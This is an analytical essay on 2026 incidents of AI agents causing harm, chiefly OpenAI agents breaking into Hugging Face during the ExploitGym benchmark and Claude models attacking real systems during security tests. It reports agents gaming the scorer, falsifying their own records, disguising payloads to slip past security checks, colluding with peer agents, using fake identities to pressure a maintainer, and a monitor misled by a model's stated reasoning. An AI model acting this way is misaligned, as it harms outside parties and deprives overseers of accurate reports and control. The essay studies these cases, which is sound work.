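The table gives the most likely answer for each case, based on the public evidence. "Unforeseen" means the system probably did not represent the harm as something its actions would cause.

| Case | What the system was doing | Harm | Place of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer | Playing a fictional character | A death, allegedly | Unforeseen or a side effect |
| Raine | Continuing a conversation agreeably | A death, allegedly | Side effect, with the danger stated in the conversation |
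| Replit | Building an app | Loss of a database | Unforeseen, or a risk it disregarded |
| Antigravity | Clearing a cache | Loss of a drive's contents | Unforeseen, if it had the wrong location |
| Shambaugh | Responding to a rejection | Damage to a person's reputation | Part of the plan, unless a human ordered it |
| Medicare | Collecting statistics | Intrusion into government systems | Intrusion a means; no known harm to individuals |
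| Philadelphia | Completing an example task | False information sent to police | False statement a means; misleading detectives unnecessary |

The most serious harms in the table have the least evidence of a plan behind them. The deaths of the two boys are far worse than a hostile blog post, but the post is the only case in which the system seems to have been working to hurt a particular person. Even there, the agent intended harm only in the weak sense that it chose its words to discredit someone, which doesn't imply that it resented him.

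The Medicare agent intended harm, if breaking into a computer system counts as harm. There is no evidence that the agent in either the Medicare or the Philadelphia case intended to hurt anyone.

### What people hand to an agent

Degioanni told Live Science that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, a password or a tool. In his view, much of what looks like independence is an agent filling in gaps that people left in their instructions. The false tip is a good example. Anthropic had listed several things the model must not do on a web page but had not included sending a form, and the model sent one.

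This explains less about the Replit case, where the agent acted against an explicit instruction. It also doesn't explain why an agent fills a gap in one way and not another. The operator's instructions not to back down left MJ Rathbun free to argue its case politely, offer the change to another project or write about the charts, but it chose to go after Shambaugh. Degioanni himself accepts that people set the goals and supply the means, "but agents ultimately decide how they'll get there".

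Both observations can be true because, as with Hilbert's argument, responsibility for a harm is a separate question from what the system was aiming at. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer, told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can avoid responsibility by saying "the AI acted on its own". An operator who tells an agent to handle its own replies may never have thought of a personal attack, but could still be careless for not reading what the agent published.

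## The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face

In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence about their motives is much better than in the Medicare case, because people from outside OpenAI could read what the agents wrote as they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report were both released on 26 August.

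### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can break into software. Each task is a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agent has to use a specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

Many tasks were accidentally made impossible to solve through the named weakness, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs have this problem. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. If the creators' estimate is right, models must have solved some of the other tasks by a forbidden route.

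From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another through internal software they shared, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

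OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that determines whether an agent has passed, would also check their transcripts to see how they had got the flag. OpenAI wasn't running any such check. The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

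### The break-in and the damage

Between 10 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems by exploiting flaws in the company's own software and using login details they had found exposed on the internet. About 700 agents took part.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and gained full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys for Hugging Face's live systems, read some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied users' private files and placed some private data in public areas of the site. One agent changed a private code collection, but the change never reached the software that Hugging Face runs for its users.

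Hugging Face itself detected the attack and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what had happened. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

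Most of this harm was intrusion, exposed data and cleanup work. The agents had enough access to do much more damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model review the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

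| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick a main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely and think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

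OpenAI's report treats the attack as an attempt to steal answers, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer mattered more. Their explanation better fits the agents' situation. Many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and they could already produce the flag. A stolen answer would have been of little use to them, but knowing how the scorer worked might have helped them pass off the flag as honestly obtained. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that a later edit to one public account of the motive toned down its wording about answer keys.

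Many agents had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face would help. The first agent to run commands on the company's machines reasoned that even if its search failed, the records there might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

The wish to help other agents seems to have mattered more than the 21 in the table suggests. Wijk and colleagues say that agents joined because they thought the attack would be useful to the group's cheating research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some of the 66 that wanted shared infrastructure may also have wanted to help the group. Experiments that agents ran on themselves before the attack are better evidence. Several agents took steps that would almost certainly make them fail their own task, because the others might learn something about the scorer from the result. One wrote, "Coordinator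 assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Others agreed only under pressure, often because they believed they had already spoiled their own chances by looking at the flag.

An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. OpenAI says it trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes the model carried this habit over to unapproved channels. That training seems a plausible source of the loyalty to peers, and a less mysterious one than sympathy for other agents.

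### What the agents knew

The agents' transcripts contradict Fortune's claim that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Fortune made the claim in July, before anyone outside OpenAI had read the transcripts, and also wrote that the AI was just completing a task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

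Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. They found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment, though they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts. The transcripts are strong evidence about the agents they quote and reasonable evidence about what was typical, but they don't establish that all 700 agents knew the hacking was unintended.

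The agents also tried to hide what they were doing, which is further evidence of knowledge. Some looked for ways past automated security checks and attached innocent-sounding descriptions to harmful material they sent to Hugging Face. Many also wanted to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small falsifications, apparently made as tests.

Most of the planned falsification was meant to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people. An agent that hides its cheating from a scorer must have some representation of the rule against cheating, but it may not have thought about the company it was breaking into. The misleading descriptions are better evidence that the agents considered Hugging Face, because the descriptions would work only if they kept someone or something there from noticing.

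A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. One thought about reporting some exposed login details but decided that this wasn't its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify. Some agents instead raised their concerns with other agents on the message board.

### The agents that held back

One agent refused to take part. It found signs of the attack, inferred that another agent had caused them and might be trying to access hidden records, and concluded, in the investigators' paraphrase, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." It had the same kind of task as the others and had seen the same evidence, so its refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the situation left agents no choice.

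When the attack took off, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. At most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with other work. The share may not hold for OpenAI's other agents, because agents usually found the message board while already looking for a way to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, so nobody knows how many of them would have joined.

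Other agents went further before holding back. One obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because of the "huge ethical risks", again in paraphrase, but kept using stolen login details to look around.

Another agent considered emailing a real researcher, from an account it had no right to use, to ask for access to a private dataset. It first asked for consent on the message board, where a second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the second agent was the one that had found the login details and opened the way into Hugging Face.

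During the break-in, one agent objected in writing to a polite email on ethical grounds, and the objection changed what another agent did next. This is some evidence that the agents' written reasoning could affect their actions. So when agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on, it was probably not because such thoughts could never change what they did.

### Means, goal and foresight

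Three kinds of harm need separate answers: the intrusion, the loss of private data, and the trouble and cost to Hugging Face.

By Ward and colleagues' test, the agents intended the intrusion as a means of getting Hugging Face's files. If Hugging Face had opened those files to them, they would have had no reason to break in. If someone had posted the scorer's code on the message board on 10 July, most of the agents would have lost their main reason for wanting the files.

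Something close to this second test happened during the attack. The agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines running the test. It sent other agents to look, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have just run out of budget.

Copying private data was also a means, at least where the agents thought the data might contain clues. Under the Model Penal Code, both acts look purposeful. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but their acts could still be purposeful, just as a burglar who breaks into a house to steal a painting that isn't there still breaks in on purpose.

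The trouble and cost to Hugging Face were side effects. The agents would have had just as much reason to break in if another hacker had been about to cause the company the same trouble. Nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that any of the agents wanted the company to suffer. An attacker with that aim would very likely have deleted the company's machines when it had the chance, and the agents did not.

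It is less clear whether the agents foresaw the trouble. One agent described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach artifact", and anyone who knows what a security breach is knows that the victim will have to investigate and repair it. A human hacker who had that thought would have caused the clean-up knowingly. But the agents wrote far more about whether they were allowed to be there than about the trouble their presence would cause. The agent that left the machines alone had plainly noticed a risk of more serious damage, such as an outage. Those that wrote nothing about this risk may have noticed and ignored it, which would be reckless, or never thought of it, which would at most be negligent.

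The agents could not easily plead that they were following orders. They did receive requests and assignments from one another and may have treated these as instructions. But only a quarter of the 100 agents in the table had an assignment among their reasons, and the orders came from other agents with no more authority than their own.

The evidence from the attack doesn't settle whether intention requires consciousness. If consciousness isn't required, the attack is an unusually well-documented case of software intentionally doing something harmful to an outside party.

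### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and pointed out that they were probably missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and eventually provided a set that they believe covers more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. Their main findings are therefore unlikely to come from a biased selection of transcripts.

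OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. It let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so much of the public account of that reasoning is paraphrase. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

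The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too long for three people to read, so the team left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The team found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had plainly deceived Hugging Face. The team members noticed no outright lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have.

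A model sympathetic to the agents would be more likely to overlook evidence that they knew the attack was out of bounds than to invent it, so this bias does little to weaken the finding that they knew. The bias matters much more for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because that finding depends on the model having reported the attempts it saw.

The investigators also could not re-run the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would still attack if it had the scorer's code or a task with a solution. The conclusions above about means and side effects depend on what the agents wrote and did, and could not be checked by resampling.

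The agreed scope left out some of the most important questions, which the team did not investigate: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The decision not to delete machines is mildly reassuring, but only one agent made it, and that agent had no obvious reason to delete them. Nobody has tested what the agents would have done if passing had required destroying something.

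### Misaligned agents or careless testing?

Cotra and her co-authors treat the attack as a case of misalignment. They say agents recognised that they were doing something their developer didn't want, sometimes began to form an ethical objection, and very rarely stopped because of it. Critics focus more on the people who ran the test, who gave the agents impossible tasks and then failed to contain them.

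Much evidence supports the second view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI's report gives the details. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving such messages, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the software they were using to communicate. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later.

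According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize at the time how significant the messages were. If so, they can't have consciously disregarded that danger, although one could still ask whether they should have seen it. The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and nothing that has come out since suggests otherwise.

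However, weak security explains how the agents got out, but explains little about what they were trying to do afterwards. Someone who walks through a shop's open back door and empties the till is still stealing, even if the shop was careless. The impossible tasks explain more, because they gave the agents a reason to cheat. Wijk and colleagues accept this, and write that an impossible task drives agents to search widely for ways round the scorer. But a person who commits fraud to meet an impossible sales target also has an understandable motive, and we don't usually conclude that the fraud was unintentional.

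OpenAI takes a position between the two. It calls the agents' behaviour misaligned, but attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept going for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. In its preliminary tests, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. If that holds up, the test conditions strongly affected how the agents behaved. The result also suggests that the models can stay within limits when someone states them explicitly, which fits better with agents that recognised a limit and crossed it than with agents that could not see one.

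The company's findings about training make this combination of circumstances look less rare. When it reviewed old training runs, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems also increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

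Nobody at OpenAI had set out to reward break-ins. But a model that training has repeatedly rewarded for getting around obstacles can get around another company's obstacles without any hostility. Tighter security would probably have protected Hugging Face that July, but the agents would still have had the habit and would probably have kept looking for other ways to cheat.

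## Other attacks during security tests and what the models believed

An actor who fires a real gun on stage, thinking it is a prop, doesn't knowingly shoot anyone. This defence doesn't fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they often wrote that the company's systems were out of bounds. In several other attacks in 2026, models wrote that their targets were part of the exercise, and often that the targets were simulated. If they believed this, they did not knowingly harm anyone, but they could still have been reckless or negligent, depending on what signs they had noticed that the targets were real.

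### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs after hearing about the Hugging Face attack. All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

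Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to find the name of someone who used a made-up company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that company instead. It downloaded user records, read chat histories and deleted an account. It wrote that the website was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. This mix-up happened in four runs of the test.

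Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software, expecting a computer in the exercise to install it. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that this wasn't the real PyPI, partly because the systems correctly gave the year as 2026.

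The third model, an unreleased research model, lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, ran tests and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it noticed a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

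In its July account, Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The models believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were attacking simulations. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. Meanwhile it got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. It never called its surroundings simulated, but it nearly always treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts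 and found no other case as serious.

### Why Anthropic changed its account

In September Anthropic withdrew the claim that the models had attacked because they thought their targets were simulated. It had based the claim on what the models wrote, and said it should have been more careful. It now attributes the attacks to "biased reasoning", which means reading the evidence selectively in ways that justified what the models were already doing, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

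Most of the evidence for bias comes from Mythos 5. Researchers took the results of the commands it ran during the attack and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly read only three results that way, about 1 per cent. It had treated 72 per cent as part of a simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

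The model could therefore recognise a real system. But the comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the instruction saying that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts that instruction has good reason to think a realistic website is fake. Mythos 5, however, kept trusting it even when strangers' computers began installing its package, and took them for scripted characters.

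Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers. About 170 actions later, the figure had fallen to around 15 per cent, and it was close to zero by the time the model published the package. The figure should have risen, because the model had seen more and more evidence that the internet was real.

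It also acknowledged possible harm more often when researchers described its answer as a private note (27 per cent of the time) than in ordinary answers (13 per cent). When it admitted a small chance of harm and researchers asked why it was carrying on, it usually lowered the estimate instead of stopping. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then, when challenged, called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. It stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7 per cent of these exchanges.

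Nobody asked these questions during the attack, and a question can prompt a thought that would not have occurred otherwise. Anthropic found that small changes in wording also made a difference. Even so, the inconsistency is hard to reconcile with a settled, honest belief that everything was fake.

The model's written belief that nothing was real also misled another AI. Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor, a language model that looks for dangerous conduct. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's explanation. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

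### Editing the evidence

Anthropic edited all three original transcripts and re-ran the models from important moments. This resampling gives a better idea of whether a belief mattered. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought PyPI was simulated, making PyPI look more real should have deterred it. The measures differ between models (for the research model, "went on" means it had not backed off within ten actions), so the rates are comparable only within each model.

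| Model | Edit | Re-runs that went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A statement that the host was live and not a replica | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, almost all only reading |
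| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced with an invented one | 100% |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the signs of reality made it more likely to say the target might be real. The share of re-runs in which it did so rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it was just as likely to go ahead. In one re-run, it wrote that the registry looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

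Mythos 5 stopped only when it was told outright that the server wasn't a replica. This fits a model that will attack a target that is probably real but not one that is certainly real, which is close to the line the Model Penal Code draws between recklessness and knowledge. It is also good evidence that Mythos 5 wasn't trying to hurt real people, since the statement would have encouraged it if it had been. But a real server would hardly announce that it wasn't a replica, so the model may instead have taken the statement as a hint from the testers about what was allowed. In 22 per cent of these re-runs, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

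Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it had permission to attack the company. When asked during the attack, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. Its most common explanation was that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company. More proof that the company was real barely changed its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access prevented most of the attacks, so the model seems to have acted on its belief about permission. Yet when researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. In re-runs of the key moments, it raised the question of ownership or authorisation on its own only 1.5 per cent of the time.

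The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring in the table than it did in July, because the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the re-runs that started from that moment. In the other re-runs, it could still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of stopping within 200 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent or whether a model that carries on once will keep carrying on.

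Researchers added an instruction telling the same model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding that its target was not working. It also admitted to at least some bias whenever they accused it of bias, which Mythos 5 seldom did.

Some of the persistence may have come more from momentum than from what the model believed about its target. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of re-runs. When it had taken three more turns, it stopped in 40 per cent. It had resumed work during those turns, but its beliefs about the target had presumably not changed much.

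### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations, the numbers that pass through a model as it processes text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a set of activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. A second tool measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a given word, such as "perhaps".

Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions in the transcript. At 44 of them (19 per cent), the first tool's description indicated that something was real, though nothing in the nearby text suggested this. The second tool found signs of uncertainty slightly more often where the model called things simulated (11.6 per cent) than in comparable passages (8.2 per cent).

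If these readings are right, the model had doubts that it did not write down. Anthropic calls the results only weakly suggestive, because the first tool can make things up and the second produces single words without context. The first tool may also describe what the model is looking at instead of what it believes. When Mythos 5 reached an online checkout that it called simulated, the tool described a real payment page, which could reflect a hidden belief or just the contents of the page.

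The evidence for deliberate rationalisation is weaker. Among 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 reported that its actions were harmless, the first tool found stable signs of rationalising in 103, or 4 per cent. Mythos 5 was writing out an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" would fit whether or not the model believed the argument. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

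### Would other models do it?

To measure how common this behaviour is, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 31 per cent, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, 33 per cent.

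These percentages don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because an AI auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. The models that called the exercise a simulation were right. A language model wrote the messages from some of the "people" in it, and those messages sounded machine-written.

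Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real. One explanation is that models hold back when they think real people are involved. The other is that a model already set on an action writes whatever makes the action acceptable. Both explanations would produce the same transcripts, so the edited re-runs are more informative. For Mythos 5, the re-runs favour the second explanation as long as the evidence is ambiguous.

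Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's poor results, but it now thinks one training decision was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. It had prepared some practice tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them, and released the version without them because employees found it much more usable.

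### The UK incident

Mythos 5 also took most of the unsanctioned actions in a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took the 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs.

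Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close to causing harm.

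The false identities don't prove that the agent knew it was dealing with real people. An agent that believed the maintainer was simulated would also expect to have to fool him, and would cover its tracks as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 did refer to the people it was targeting as "personas". In August, AISI said its analysis gave "a mixed picture" of whether and when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

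AISI also gave some agents a faulty task description, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the limits. That would explain only some of the behaviour, because agents did similar things in runs where they had everything they needed.

### Attacking someone it calls real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated what Mythos 5 believed in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements or clues indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on, with another program simulating the results of its commands, or asked it about the maintainer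 directly.

After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement was enough. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the result the model had just read, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of earlier work and then let the model take up to 50 turns. The fading scope reminder suggests that a few turns can make a large difference. The models also faced different targets, and Mythos 5 may find it easier to doubt that a maintainer is real than a plain statement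 about a server.

The gap between the model's answers and its actions could mean that it knew the attack would hurt someone and didn't care, or that the question made it think about harm it was otherwise ignoring. The second reading has some support. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model. They suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

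Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that he must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument like this one and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. Because all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, they describe the model's thinking as "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task.

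The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it appears. The maintainer was real, so a model could easily find sound arguments that he was and wouldn't have needed bad ones. The comparison between models is more convincing, because Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Claude models did. If the errors came simply from being bad at weighing evidence, you would expect Mythos 5 to make fewer of them.

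In a larger test with 100 invented hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. When Mythos 5 did not try this, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

The low figures for the newer Claude models may reflect evaluation awareness, meaning that the models recognised they were being tested. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer models did so far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether awareness or better training explains the improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues say only that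 they can't rule awareness out. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its commands were made up, so its 32 per cent figure is weak evidence of what it would do to someone it believed was real.

Anthropic's own review of the UK incident, published on the same day in October, also found that Mythos 5 stood out. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model began the attack in 83 per cent of re-runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The agreement between the two reviews is reassuring, but the teams shared findings as they worked, and both had an interest in the outcome because AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model.

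METR, which took part in the Hugging Face investigation, is meant to review both cases as an outside party. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In late October, AISI said it was also sharing its transcripts and the relevant access with METR.

The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as well as Anthropic, among the companies that disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents within a few months. Kumari mentions Meta's model Muse Spark when discussing weaknesses in how companies isolate their tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say incidents with OpenAI, Meta and Google models are consistent with their conclusions. These disclosures make it unlikely that one developer's training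 is the whole explanation. But a breach alone doesn't show what a model believed, so each incident would need the same kind of experiment before anyone could call it a mistake or something worse.

### Mistake or recklessness?

Some of this can reasonably be called a mistake. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Much of their training also takes place in simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines them to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying that the setting was fake. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway", which was true. A model used to such settings could honestly mistake a real system for a simulated one.

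However, an honest belief doesn't rule out recklessness. Suppose the actor notices the gun is unusually heavy, thinks it might be real, tells himself that props are getting more realistic, and fires. He believes the gun is a prop, but he also saw the risk and dismissed it for a bad reason. Mythos 5 did much the same when it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be wrong and then decided, because of the date, that this couldn't be the real one. It never systematically tested that conclusion, even when it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which would be an odd thing for a hacking exercise to require. The only benefit of taking the risk was a better test result, so the risk was unjustifiable in the Code's sense.

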